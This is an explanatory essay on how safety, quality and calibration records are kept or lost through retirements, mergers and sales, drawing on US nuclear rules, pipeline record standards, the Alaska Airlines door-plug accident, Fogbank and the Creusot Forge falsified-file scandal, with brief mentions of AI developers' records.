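# Keeping safety records intact through staff turnover, mergers and sales: high-hazard industries and AI development

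## What do quality and calibration records prove?

Owners of reactors, pipelines, aircraft and pressure vessels keep records of how the equipment was built, inspected and tested, and of how accurate the measuring instruments were. Regulators, insurers and later owners rely on these records because much of the equipment is underground, inside concrete or too radioactive to approach. Records can go missing when staff retire, companies merge or plants are sold. AI developers keep similar records of how they trained a model and how it performed in safety tests, and they also lose staff and change owners.

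### One weld in a sealed vessel

Welders join the plates of a steel tank in a workshop, and a crew installs it in a concrete cell. Once the tank is filled with radioactive liquid, nobody can enter the cell again. Engineers at the Hanford nuclear waste site in Washington State have had to deal with vessels like this. If the owner of such a tank says that one weld, weld 14, is sound, why should anyone believe it?

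The main evidence that weld 14 is sound is a radiograph. An examiner put a radiation source on one side of the weld and film on the other. A cavity absorbs less radiation than solid steel, so it shows up as a dark mark. The film has no mark worse than the design code allows. But this proves little without a map of the vessel showing that the film depicts weld 14, and a certificate showing that the examiner knew how to take and read such films.

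The film and its signed sheet are a *quality record*, a finished document showing that a specific item or activity met a specific requirement. The film, sheet, map and certificate together make an *audit trail*, the linked set of records that lets an outsider trace a claim back to who did what to which item, when, and with what result. The links matter as much as the documents, because without the map the owner has film of a good weld but can't tell which weld it is.

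Quality records also depend on the accuracy of instruments. The examiner checks the darkness of the film with a densitometer, because a film that is too pale or too dark can hide a flaw. If the densitometer was inaccurate, the examiner may have accepted a film that should have been retaken. A *calibration record* is the record of comparing a measuring instrument with a reference standard, including the errors found. A reader can use it to judge how far to trust the instrument's readings, but it is not direct evidence about any weld. Since one densitometer may be used to check hundreds of films, one bad calibration can weaken hundreds of quality records.

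The radiograph of weld 14 proves that, on one day in a workshop, a competent person found no unacceptable flaw of the kind that film can show. It does not prove that "Weld 14 will not leak at its design pressure for 40 years". That is a *safety claim*, a statement that a system is safe in a stated respect under stated conditions. A tight crack lying across the beam may leave no mark on the film, and corrosion begins only once the tank is in use. To get from the film to the claim, the owner has to argue about the steel, the liquid, the loads and the rate of corrosion. A structured argument like this, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use is called a *safety case*. If the film is lost, the argument can still be logical, but one of its premises no longer has evidence to support it.

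### What US nuclear rules require

US quality assurance rules for nuclear plants date from 1970 and are in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition, has 18 criteria, including Criterion XII on measuring equipment and Criterion XVII on records.

Under Criterion XVII, the plant owner must keep enough records "to furnish evidence of activities affecting quality". These records include operating logs, materials analyses, the results of reviews, inspections, tests and audits, and the qualifications of people, procedures and equipment. An inspection or test record must at least identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and any action taken on deficiencies. People must be able to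 identify and retrieve the records. The owner largely decides how long to keep them, where, and who is responsible for them, subject to other applicable regulations.

Criterion XII requires the owner to control, calibrate and adjust tools, gauges and instruments at set intervals so that they stay accurate within necessary limits. It does not mention records. Criterion XVII covers calibration records through its reference to the qualifications of equipment. Neither criterion mentions the *as-found reading*, which is an instrument's error when it arrives for calibration, before any adjustment, and which helps show whether earlier measurements were right. Appendix B leaves such detail to industry standards.

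Three other criteria are relevant to weld 14. Criterion VIII requires that each part remain identifiable through fabrication, installation and use, by a number on the part or on records traceable to it. Criterion IX requires that qualified people carry out welding and nondestructive testing, such as radiography, using qualified procedures. Criterion X requires the owner to monitor methods, equipment and personnel during any work that nobody can usefully inspect afterwards. For such work, the records of the process may remain the only evidence.

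Some suppliers fall short of these requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes lists of supplier inspections that ended in a formal finding. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* has 24 entries under Criterion XII, from December 2007 to August 2024. The companion list for Criterion XVII has 12, from 2006 to 2014. Neither list gives the total number of inspections, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A finding about a gauge or a file also does not mean that the part was defective.

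An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, but so far the revision has not changed Criteria XII and XVII of Appendix B. On 25 March 2026, the NRC affirmed Part 53, a new, voluntary licensing route for reactors that Campbell (2026) describes in *Navigating Nuclear*. Five days later, it amended Appendix B to add references to Part 53 in the introduction and in the criteria on design and procurement.

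The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would make a larger change by creating Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of technical advisers, reviewed the proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Appendix T has 11 criteria instead of 18. Only repeat plants could use it, and only if their safety equipment is unchanged from the first plant of the design and the applicant has procedures for carrying out the quality programme. NRC staff told the committee that they had compared the two appendices and that Appendix T supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B. The committee found Appendix T adequate for repeat plants and suggested considering it for first plants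 too.

Appendix T may remove the need for NRC oversight of suppliers, and so could end the kind of inspection that produced the two lists of findings for plants under it. Everyone else would stay under Appendix B, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, and the NRC's chairman was aiming for a final decision around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The first major change to reactor rules the agency completed under the order was a separate rule on reusing data from government demonstration reactors, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported in October 2026.

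### Traceable, verifiable and complete

Appendix B sets out what records must cover. The most clearly worded test of whether a record is good enough comes from pipeline regulation. The maximum pressure at which an operator may run a pipeline often depends on decades-old records of the pipe. After a gas pipeline ruptured and burned at San Bruno, California, in September 2010, the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), pressed operators on these records. PHMSA said they must be traceable, verifiable and complete, and defined those words in an advisory bulletin in the Federal Register (2012).

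A *traceable* record is one that a reader can clearly link to original information about a particular pipeline segment or facility. Examples include pipe mill records, purchase requisitions, and as-built documents that give the pipe's strength, seam type, wall thickness and diameter. PHMSA was wary of transcribed records because copying can introduce errors, so in many cases the operator should check them against other documents.

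*Verifiable* means that a separate document confirms the information. For example, a purchase order shows what pipe a company ordered, and a laboratory test on a piece cut from the delivered pipe confirms what it received. PHMSA generally accepts a sworn statement only as a supporting document, and only if someone familiar with the test or inspection prepared and signed it at the time. A retired inspector therefore can't replace a lost record with a statement written from memory thirty years later.

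A *complete* record has a signature, date or other mark showing that somebody finished it. For a pressure test, it should also give the pipe segment, who ran the test, how long it lasted, the test medium, the temperatures, accurate pressure readings and, where relevant, the elevation. PHMSA's example of an incomplete record is a sheet showing that a test started, failed and restarted, with no conclusive sign that the pipe ever passed.

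*Material Verification*, a set of PHMSA training slides by St. Germain, describes a real case in which all this worked. Florida Gas Transmission had to support the pressure limit for a single pipeline segment. Its alignment sheet, a drawing of the route, listed work order 28154. The water-pressure test log and the pressure chart had the same number, and the log also gave the matching positions along the line. The list of materials included the work order number and purchase order numbers, which led to the steel mill's test report on the pipe. Because several clerks had recorded the same work order number, an outsider could trace the pressure limit back to the mill.

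The standard protects against dishonesty less well than it appears to. A forged sheet can carry the right segment number and a signature, and so pass as traceable and complete. A checker can catch the forgery only by verifying the sheet against a second document with an independent origin, because two documents typed from the same wrong list will agree.

### Five situations behind one phrase

People say "the record is missing" in at least five different situations, and what they should believe about weld 14 depends on which one applies.

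If nobody ever radiographed the weld, the only evidence about it is what people know of that workshop's welds in general. The omission is also a bad sign, because a crew that skipped the radiograph on one weld may have skipped it on others.

A weld may also lack a record because the examiner radiographed it, saw nothing wrong on the film and never wrote it up. Such a weld is more likely to be sound than one that nobody examined, because a welder would probably have repaired any serious flaw the film showed. But it is hard to show that the examination happened without indirect evidence, such as an invoice for film or a time sheet showing that the examiner was in the workshop that day.

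The position is better if someone made the record and the company later lost or destroyed it, provided something such as an index entry shows that it once existed. The cause of the loss then matters a good deal. A flood that ruins a whole basement destroys good and bad films alike, so the gap is not evidence against weld 14. If the only missing films come from one troubled week, the gap looks more like a warning.

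Sometimes a record still exists, but nobody can find it or match it to its item. Suppose a box holds ten films of the vessel's ten welds, one for each, and the map showing which film belongs to which weld is lost. The loss does no harm if all ten films are clean, because every weld then has a clean film, but if one film shows a crack, all ten welds are suspect. PHMSA is stricter in the Federal Register bulletin, where it says a record that nobody can link to a pipe segment is not a complete record for that segment. That seems right as a general rule, since a real box rarely holds exactly one film for each weld.

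The record may also exist but be false. Such a record proves nothing, but a search for gaps will not find it. It is usually worse than a missing record, because the owner relies on it and runs the equipment harder than its real condition allows. The cause may be a forged signature, which casts doubt on everything else the same person signed, or an honest copying error, which casts doubt on everything else taken from the same list.

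A missing record can mean that nobody did the work, that nobody wrote it down, or that somebody destroyed the file. Telling these apart takes evidence from other sources, and the owner has an obvious interest in the most favorable explanation. PHMSA's default is that operators should take a more conservative approach where records are "unknown or unknowable". That is a sensible precaution, but missing records don't show that the pipe is weak.

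### Equipment outlasts its record-keepers

For much of a nuclear plant's life, nobody can simply ask the person who did the original inspections. An original US reactor licence runs for 40 years. A renewal now adds up to 20, and the NRC's July 2026 proposal would raise that to 40. Most US reactors are already past their first 40 years, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). An examiner who signed a film at 30, in the year the plant got its licence, would be 90 at the end of a 20-year renewal and 110 at the end of a 40-year one.

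The regulator loses experienced staff too. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Software changes even faster than staff. A plant from the 1970s began with records on paper and film, which may since have moved through several databases, and a weld number could be lost in any of those moves.

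Suppliers also move. The NRC's Criterion XII list has a May 2008 entry for Namco Controls, Inc., of Lancaster, South Carolina, but the follow-up inspection in December 2009 was at Namco Controls Corporation in Elizabethtown, North Carolina. Appendix B partly guards against this problem by requiring the owner to keep at the plant the documentary evidence that purchased material met its requirements. But that evidence can be a certificate, and the calibration records behind it may still be with the supplier, which may have moved.

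A plant's owner can also change. General Design Criterion 1, another part of the nuclear rules, requires the licensee to keep records of the design, fabrication, erection and testing of safety equipment under its control for the life of the unit, according to the text reproduced by What is Nuclear. The definitions in the eCFR text include any legal successor, so a company that takes over the plant and its licence also takes over the duty to keep the film of weld 14, whether or not the seller handed it over.

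## How are records lost when people leave?

A plant that keeps the same owner for forty years can still lose the radiograph of a weld, even if nobody destroys it, because the people who filed it will leave. An inspector retires without passing on knowledge that the filing system depended on, or a job that produced records stops getting done, and nobody notices until someone needs the evidence.

### Files that only one person can find

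Suppose the inspector who looked after the vessel's radiographs filed them by workshop job number, because that was how the films arrived. She knew which job number belonged to which vessel, and that the box marked "B rework" held the films taken after repairs. She never wrote an index, since anyone who wanted a film asked her. After she retires, the films are still in the cabinet in perfect condition, but her replacement can't interpret the labels on several hundred envelopes. In the pipeline standard's terms, the records are no longer traceable, though for a few years he may be able to phone her and ask what the labels mean.

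Misreading a former employee's label can do more harm than being unable to read it. If "14R" meant "weld 14, repaired" but the replacement takes it to mean "weld 14, right-hand side", he may attach a film to the wrong weld and believe that the audit trail is complete.

Records on a personal drive or in a personal email account are easier to lose for good. The official file may hold a signed certificate, while the raw readings behind it, or the message in which a designer accepted a deviation, are on one engineer's laptop. When he leaves, an IT technician closes his account and wipes the laptop for the next employee, not knowing that it held a quality record. The plant was already falling short of Appendix B while the engineer was there, because his colleagues could not find the records without him. AI developers have a similar problem with datasets whose creators have left.

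### An audit that stops when its organiser goes

Some records exist only because somebody repeats a task. If one quality manager runs the yearly internal audit, keeps the checklist and remembers the date, the audit can stop when she leaves, even though nobody decided to end it. Gaps in other records then last longer, because the audit was the company's main chance of finding them.

The NRC (2021) found lapsed and missing audits at Industrial Nuclear Co., a firm in San Leandro, California, that makes shielded containers for radioactive sources, including devices of the kind used to radiograph welds. The company's own procedure required it to audit every part of its quality programme within 12 months. In January 2016 it opened a corrective action report, an internal form for tracking a fault until it is fixed, because the 2015 audit had left out parts of the programme. The company planned to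 correct this in the 2016 audit but performed no audit that year, and the report was still open when inspectors arrived in May 2021.

The company could not produce its audit records for 2017 to 2019. The inspectors treated these as lost and cited the company for poor control of its records. They also cited it for 2016, but because that year's audit never took place. The company had also lost records of receipt inspections (checks on material arriving from suppliers), and its procedures did not explain how to control electronic records.

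In 2017 NRC inspectors found that the company had revised a drawing cited in the certificate for one of its devices without first getting approval. The NRC considered the matter minor because it understood that the company had entered it in its corrective action system. Four years later the company could not produce a form or log entry for it.

The inspectors also found that staff had been using an alloy analyser since 2011 without a written procedure. The instrument identifies a metal's composition, and staff used it to confirm that parts were the right grade of steel. The NRC worried that somebody might do the test badly. The missing procedure also weakens the records. When the operator leaves, nobody can say how she prepared the surface or how many readings she took, so her past results become harder to defend.

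The 2021 audit was sound, and the inspectors found no significant problems with the control and calibration of the caliper, micrometer and torque wrench they sampled. All three violations were at Severity Level IV, the lowest on the NRC's scale.

The inspection report gives no cause for the gaps and mentions no departure. It lists two people on the company's side, a quality assurance manager and a consultant, so the department may have been small enough for one resignation to disrupt its work. It does not give their start dates or name anyone who did the work before them. The NRC ordered the company to explain the reason for each violation in writing. The inspection findings alone are equally consistent with a quality manager leaving and with a stable staff that kept poor files.

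QSA Global, another company that the NRC inspects, has also replied to a notice of violation. The public index entry for the NRC's *QSA Global reply to Notice of Violation* (2026) lists a release date of 9 March and an inspection number in the same series as Industrial Nuclear's. The entry does not give the subject of the violation, so it is not evidence that QSA Global lost records.

### A step that a replacement does not know to record

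An experienced worker knows which unusual jobs need a form. Her replacement learns the routine work, which never requires that form, and later does an unusual job without filling one out. Searching the archive won't reveal the gap, because the record was never made.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to two days in September 2023 at Boeing's factory in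 Renton, Washington.

Workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug to reach five faulty rivets next to it. Boeing required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that the company had already accepted. The record lists the steps for putting the part back and the signatures needed at each step, so it also serves as instructions for the next shift. On 17 September, someone noted in the production log that a removal record had to be written before any removal. By the following morning, the plug had been opened without one.

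On the evening of 19 September, when no one from the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without its bolts. The next day a quality inspector signed off the rivet work. Her task was to check that every step on file had been signed for, and the file had no step about bolts because there was no record of the plug's removal. She did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug.

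The worker who usually opened door plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors. He was still with the company but was on leave on both days. He had shown one or possibly two colleagues how to do the job. The four other door workers the NTSB interviewed each had less than two years on 737 doors, and none had ever opened a plug. They had had little chance to learn, since from 2022 until this aircraft was in production, Renton recorded opening or removing plugs on only six aircraft, while it was building at least 30 a month. New staff learned by watching older ones, mostly on routine tasks, and Boeing kept no record of who had learned what.

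Boeing lost many experienced people in the years after two fatal 737 MAX crashes. It cut production after the crashes and stopped replacing staff who left. The pandemic brought further reductions, especially among those old enough to retire. In 2022 the company hired quickly, taking on many people who had never worked in manufacturing. A Boeing vice president estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from close to half to 25 or 30 per cent over ten years. The NTSB criticised Boeing for never assessing the risks of this change. It also wrote that a relatively inexperienced workforce can meet quality standards if it has thorough training, clear guidance and effective oversight.

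The evidence counts against blaming the missing record on inexperienced workers alone. The NTSB could not determine whether the people who opened the plug lacked training, because it never found out who they were. Every door worker it interviewed had written removal records before, and even the newest understood that taking hardware off an installation generally required one. The written procedure was very hard to use. It ran to more than 50 pages and had more exceptions than instructions, and Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. Workers had been failing to follow it properly for at least ten years before the accident, including when the workforce was more experienced. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight.

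### A technique that nobody wrote down

A welder may let the plate warm a little longer on damp days, a habit that no procedure mentions. The records show that her welds pass but not why, so after she retires, the workshop can follow the written procedure exactly and get worse welds.

The best-known case is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. In the 2000s, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed new Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, but the work was delayed. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, the agency had "kept few records of the process" when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had retired or left. All the production facilities except a small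 pilot plant were also gone.

NNSA disputed this in a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), denying that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said that it had closed and dismantled the old plant, and that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties. But it conceded that retirements and departures had complicated the work. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an agency can have the list of ingredients and steps and still lack people who can make a usable product from them.

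TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an account from a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. Staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, and the new plant produced a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed the missing impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back. The old records most likely gave the steps without explaining that the impurity mattered. The people who made the original material may not have known either, in which case even the most careful handover would have missed it.

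The first refurbished W76 was delayed a year, from September 2007 to September 2008, and the extra cost was $69 million. GAO attributed $22 million of this to fixing the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute material and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby.

GAO attributed the delay and the extra cost to NNSA's failure to carry out a plan that GAO thought might have avoided both, rather than to the loss of knowledge itself. NNSA knew in 2000 that it had lost the knowledge, and it sensibly planned to build the new facility early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But the facility opened about a year late, which GAO says corresponded almost exactly to the delay in the warhead. NNSA also moved money away from the pilot plant after 2003 and did less work there than planned. It set the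 substitute aside until 2007, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of a trained workforce. The center was arguing against a senator's campaign for new weapons and facilities, so it had a reason to play down the workforce problem, but GAO's evidence supports its conclusion. GAO later closed its recommendation on realistic schedules as not implemented and noted that the problem persisted.

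Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still uses records from the Rocky Flats Plant, which closed altogether. It says the plant's teams had built thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and had documented every process in detail. This account comes from a laboratory that values the archive, and nobody has had to test the records by restarting Rocky Flats from them. Still, it suggests that records can remain useful after a whole workforce leaves, if people wrote enough down while they were there.

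### How much of the loss is due to turnover?

Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist, studied how the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore created knowledge and taught it to newcomers. He divided their history into charismatic, routine and virtual periods, though he admitted that this division was schematic. He also asked what happened to learning as the laboratories lost nuclear testing, their central experimental practice. This kind of history can help explain why younger scientists know different things from older ones, but it can't show how many records are lost when someone retires.

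The investigations at Boeing and NNSA contain figures, but none that measure how many records were lost because people left. GAO counted dollars and months, and the NTSB collected years of experience and numbers of procedural violations. To blame a departure for a lost record, an investigator would have to show that the record or the knowledge once existed, that only the person who left had it, and that nothing else explains the loss. Fogbank comes closest to meeting this test, since even NNSA agreed that experienced people had left and that this made the work harder. But NNSA had also dismantled the plant and, according to GAO, had never kept many records.

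The refurbishment of the W87, an earlier warhead, gives some idea of how badly NNSA's projects could go for other reasons. It ran about two years late and more than $300 million over its original cost, and GAO attributed much of this to weak management and unclear leadership. Even this comparison is imperfect, because GAO also blamed problems with training technicians and the difficulty of restarting a production complex that had decayed through disuse.

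Case reports are also a biased sample. The NTSB went to Renton because a panel had fallen off an aircraft, and GAO looked at Fogbank because warheads were late. Nobody investigates when a 25-year veteran retires and her colleagues can still find every file. So case reports, however many there are, don't show how often departures lead to disaster.

After the accident, Boeing reviewed its records and found 62 occasions since 2018 on which staff had documented opening or removing a door plug. The review could not find any openings that staff had not documented, so nobody can say whether such lapses became more common as experienced workers left.

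A plant could measure the effect of departures more directly. Before an employee leaves, a manager could pick a random sample of the records in that person's care and ask a colleague to find them without help, then repeat the test a year later. Doing the same for employees who stay would show how many records are lost anyway. The difference between the two groups would be a fair estimate of how many records were lost because people left.

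## How are records lost or inherited unchecked when a business is sold?

A sale can affect a company's whole archive of safety records, whereas a resignation takes one person's knowledge. The archive may be separated from the equipment it describes, or it may pass intact to a new owner who never reads it. The second problem can go unnoticed for longer because no records are missing.

### What the buyer gets

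Suppose the workshop that built the tank with weld 14 belongs to a large engineering group, which decides to sell the workshop. The tank's owner has the radiograph, but the workshop still has the calibration records for the densitometer the examiner used.

In a share sale, the buyer purchases the company that runs the workshop. The company keeps its contracts, debts and records, and only its shareholders change. In an asset sale, the buyer purchases only listed items, such as the building, the machines and certain contracts, and the seller keeps everything else. If the list covers only "files of current customers" and the tank left the workshop in 1987, the densitometer records stay with the seller, which no longer makes tanks and has little reason to look after them.

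Records are usually safer in a share sale, but a company inside a group rarely keeps all of its records itself. The inspection database may run on the group's servers, under a licence that covers only the group's own companies. Boxes of records from several factories may be stored in one warehouse, with an index that only the group's archivist understands. The archivist will probably stay with the seller, as will the metallurgist who advised all the factories. The seller may now be a competitor, and its staff may not be free to answer the sold company's questions.

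Buyers usually deal with shared systems through a transitional service agreement, under which the seller keeps running them for a fixed time, often a year or two. A buyer who leaves the move until access is about to end may export the database as thousands of separate documents, which keeps every sheet but loses the links between a film, its weld map and the examiner's certificate. Records also get mixed up after a merger when two companies that each had a job number 2204 start to share one database.

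Some records survive the sale but are lost later. Suppose a contract required the workshop to keep a tank's test records for ten years after delivery, and the sale took place in year eight. Two years later, a clerk finds boxes of records past their retention date, from a customer he has never heard of, and shreds them. The rules allow this, even though the tank may have thirty years of service left.

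The buyer could in principle discover gaps in the records before paying, but its advisers seldom compare a test report with the raw readings behind it. Their examination of the business, called due diligence, often lasts only weeks, and they look mainly for things that affect the price, such as debts, lawsuits and large contracts. They may read a sample of the contracts and confirm that the workshop has a valid quality certificate.

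The company that takes over a plant, product or licence after a sale or merger is its *successor*, and customers soon ask it for assurances. For example, its quality manager might find a 1987 certificate for a tank weld, copy the details onto the new letterhead and sign it. She means only that the old certificate is on file, but the customer thinks she is confirming that the weld is sound. After two more sales, four people may have signed for the weld, though the only evidence is still the first examiner's reading of a single X-ray film.

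### Areva buys a forge

Creusot Forge, in Burgundy, shapes very large steel ingots into parts for nuclear reactors. *Cuve de l'EPR de Flamanville*, Tronchet's investigation for the radio station France Inter, reports that the forge nearly closed several times after Creusot-Loire went bankrupt in 1984. A businessman, Michel-Yves Bolloré, took it over in 2003. Many managers left, the subcontractors who came in did not always know the trade, and the forge had to scrap parts.

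In December 2005 and May 2006, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, warned EDF, which runs France's reactors, about quality problems at the forge. ASN's head at the time visited the forge and came back dismayed. He told Areva, the reactor builder that bought parts there, to find another supplier or buy the forge.

Areva bought Sfarsteel, which had almost 400 staff and four production sites around Le Creusot, under an agreement it announced on 8 September 2006 (Areva, 2006). It called the purchase strategic because orders for new reactors were picking up and forged parts were essential to them. Tronchet puts the price at €170 million, for two sites that had cost Bolloré about €800,000 three years earlier.

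Areva therefore knew it was buying a troubled factory. It also acquired the factory's files, which went back to 1965. Some contained test results that differed from those the factory had given its customers, and Areva took almost ten years to report this.

### A flaw in a part with a clean file

In late 2014, tests on a vessel head like those made for the new Flamanville 3 reactor found an area with too much carbon, according to World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks* (2016). Excess carbon lowers the steel's toughness, its ability to stop a crack from spreading. The Le Creusot forge had made Flamanville's own two heads in 2006 and 2007.

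*La sûreté des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2017) is the record of a parliamentary hearing at which Areva, EDF and ASN explained the case. Earlier rules had required tests only in set zones of a part, and the area with the excess carbon was outside them, so EDF found no irregularity when it later reread the manufacturing files of the two Flamanville heads.

ASN nevertheless asked for a wider review of the forge, because it had already seen several smaller quality problems there. Areva had also found irregularities in how the laboratory used its tensile machines, which pull samples apart to measure their strength. Areva hired the inspection firm Lloyd's Register Apave, whose auditors interviewed staff and made checks in June and July 2015.

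De Clercq reported for Reuters that Apave had found the forge generally well organised and controlled since 2010. But the forge's internal audits had produced more than 40 negative findings each year from 2011 to 2014, and the forge had not thoroughly analysed their root causes. Apave said it could reach no overall conclusion about the years before 2010.

That was a fair statement of what it knew, since interviews with present staff reveal little about what their predecessors did in 1985. But the regulator, ASN (2016), called the review "relatively superficial" and told Areva to go back at least to 2004, when the forge made its first parts for Flamanville's type of reactor. Apave had also been too confident about the years since 2010, because Areva later found altered or missing values for parts made as recently as 2012.

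### Two lines in the margin

In the second phase, inspectors examined the manufacturing files. Early in 2016 they found some that contained contradictory documents for the same test on the same part. Somebody had marked these files with a pair of lines, so the review team called them "barred files". An ASN director told the Le Déaut and Sido hearing that the lines indicated deviations the forge had not disclosed. Areva interviewed current and former employees to confirm the practice.

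Areva then searched more than 9,000 nuclear and non-nuclear files for the lines. It found 430 barred files, 283 of them for nuclear parts. On 25 April 2016 it reported irregularities in the checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which appeared to be in service in French plants, according to ASN.

ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016) describes inconsistencies, changes and omissions in information about forging, heat treatment, mechanical tests and chemical analyses. By June, EDF had counted 80 irregularities at 21 of its operating reactors. Nineteen of the irregularities concerned the customer's specifications or the manufacturing code. Many of the rest presumably breached the forge's own procedures. Such breaches matter less for the strength of the steel, but they still mean that the customer received an incomplete account.

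For about three months, the review relied on lines in the margin made by the people who had hidden the problems. The lines made the search quick, but they did not mark every affected file. In July 2016 Areva sampled unmarked files and found the same kinds of deviation.

One of the worst cases, which had no lines, concerned a steam generator meant for the Gravelines 5 reactor. A steam generator is the large heat exchanger in which reactor water boils a separate supply of water. The forge had broken small samples of the steel and recorded the energy each absorbed, which had to be at least 60 joules. The report in the forge's archive gave 42, 42 and 165 joules, but the file that ASN received gave 98, 120 and 165. Someone had changed the two failing results to passing ones. EDF found the discrepancy by rereading the whole file before installation, and it did not install the steam generator.

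Areva now had to read all of the files on nuclear components, about 6,000 in total. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 3,854 of them matched forgings installed in nuclear plants, and Tronchet puts the total at four million pages. Reviewers compared each file with the technical requirements, the contract, the regulations in force when the forge made the part, and the forge's internal rules.

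Areva was checking its own factory, and a Greenpeace specialist told Tronchet that he expected such an audit to find little. However, EDF's engineers separately analysed Areva's evaluations, and ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant* records that inspectors from six countries examined the review method in late 2016. Areva also reported many deviations, which makes a whitewash less likely. But none of this can rule out falsification in files where the forge kept no second version.

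### Fessenheim 2 and the restart condition

The most serious case in an operating reactor involved the lower shell of a steam generator at Fessenheim 2. When a large ingot cools, carbon and impurities collect towards the top, so the forge cuts that end off. In 2008 the shell came out too short for the forge to make the cut. The forge recorded the problem and the decision to continue production on an internal sheet, but told neither EDF nor ASN. In 2012 ASN issued a test certificate for the finished steam generator.

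EDF shut the reactor down on 13 June 2016 to investigate, and ASN suspended the certificate on 18 July. Areva could not cut a sample from a shell in use, so it made representative shells and tested their steel. It submitted its case in July 2017, and an expert committee considered it in February 2018. ASN lifted the suspension on 12 March 2018, nearly 20 months after imposing it. Industrial Info Resources' *Reactor at France's Oldest Nuclear Plant Cleared for Restart* reports that ASN had concluded that the steel's mechanical properties matched the assumptions in the original design studies.

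The file alone could not settle such cases. For a similar shell for Flamanville 3, the forge should have cut off 22 per cent of the ingot but removed only 10 per cent, and the file that ASN received listed 23 per cent.

In September 2017 ASN extended the checks to the whole fleet. Under the order described in ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017), EDF had to submit the results of each reactor's file review at least two months before restarting it after refuelling. ASN would allow the restart only after analysing them. Because the reactor could not produce electricity until then, EDF had a strong reason to finish the reviews.

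The files for the first twelve reactors contained 601 deviations, about 50 per reactor. This count isn't directly comparable with the 89 irregularities found across the operating fleet in 2016, because the new review also included departures from the forge's internal rules. ASN asked for further justification in some of the early cases and found none that required repair or replacement before restart. EDF and Framatome, as Areva's reactor business was by then called, finished the review of forged parts in 2018. ASN reported no new deviation harmful to safety, although some tests were outstanding and the review of cast parts was continuing.

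### Why regulators thought the parts were safe

British and American regulators also concluded that the parts in service posed no safety problem, but their reasoning relied on the forge's own records to different degrees.

In *Trip Report*, NRC inspectors Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano (2017) say they learned that four of about 400 marked files concerned forgings sold to US plants. They reviewed six discrepancy notices from three of the plants. A reactor vessel head at Arkansas Nuclear One had less aluminium and nickel than the forge's specification required, though it met the specification of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Two shells at Millstone had gone through a third heat treatment, which ASME's rules allowed but the forge's procedure did not. The forge had shaped three shells for VC Summer at the wrong temperature and later heat-treated them to relieve stress. In each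 case the final mechanical test results were acceptable, and the inspectors judged Areva's evaluation reasonable.

The mechanical tests are the weak point because manufacturers often run them in their own laboratories. Creusot did so for the Gravelines 5 steam generator, and somebody changed the results. If a reviewer accepts a wrong temperature because the test results were good, that decision is only as reliable as the test record. Areva partly recognised this problem and was repeating nearly 4,000 tensile tests.

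Regulators also had grounds for confidence that depended less on the forge. World Nuclear News' *US regulator has no safety concerns over Areva-supplied parts* reports that the NRC relied on structural evaluations, programmes for managing ageing materials, and years of service in which inspections had found no safety issues. The British regulator, ONR, sent its own specialists to Le Creusot to sample the manufacturing files for the Sizewell B reactor, as its *Irregularities in documention of Areva made components* (2016) describes. It found nothing that challenged continued operation, and it also drew confidence from inspections of the reactor itself.

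An inspection in service can find a crack, but it can't measure how well the steel would resist one in an accident. EDF relied mainly on safety margins for that. Its head of nuclear operations told the Le Déaut and Sido hearing that designers leave large margins and that deviations use up part of them without making a reactor unsafe. This is a good argument as long as somebody knows the steel's true properties and can work out how much margin is left. The conclusion is therefore strongest for Fessenheim 2, where Areva produced new evidence about the steel, and weaker where reviewers had only the old test sheet.

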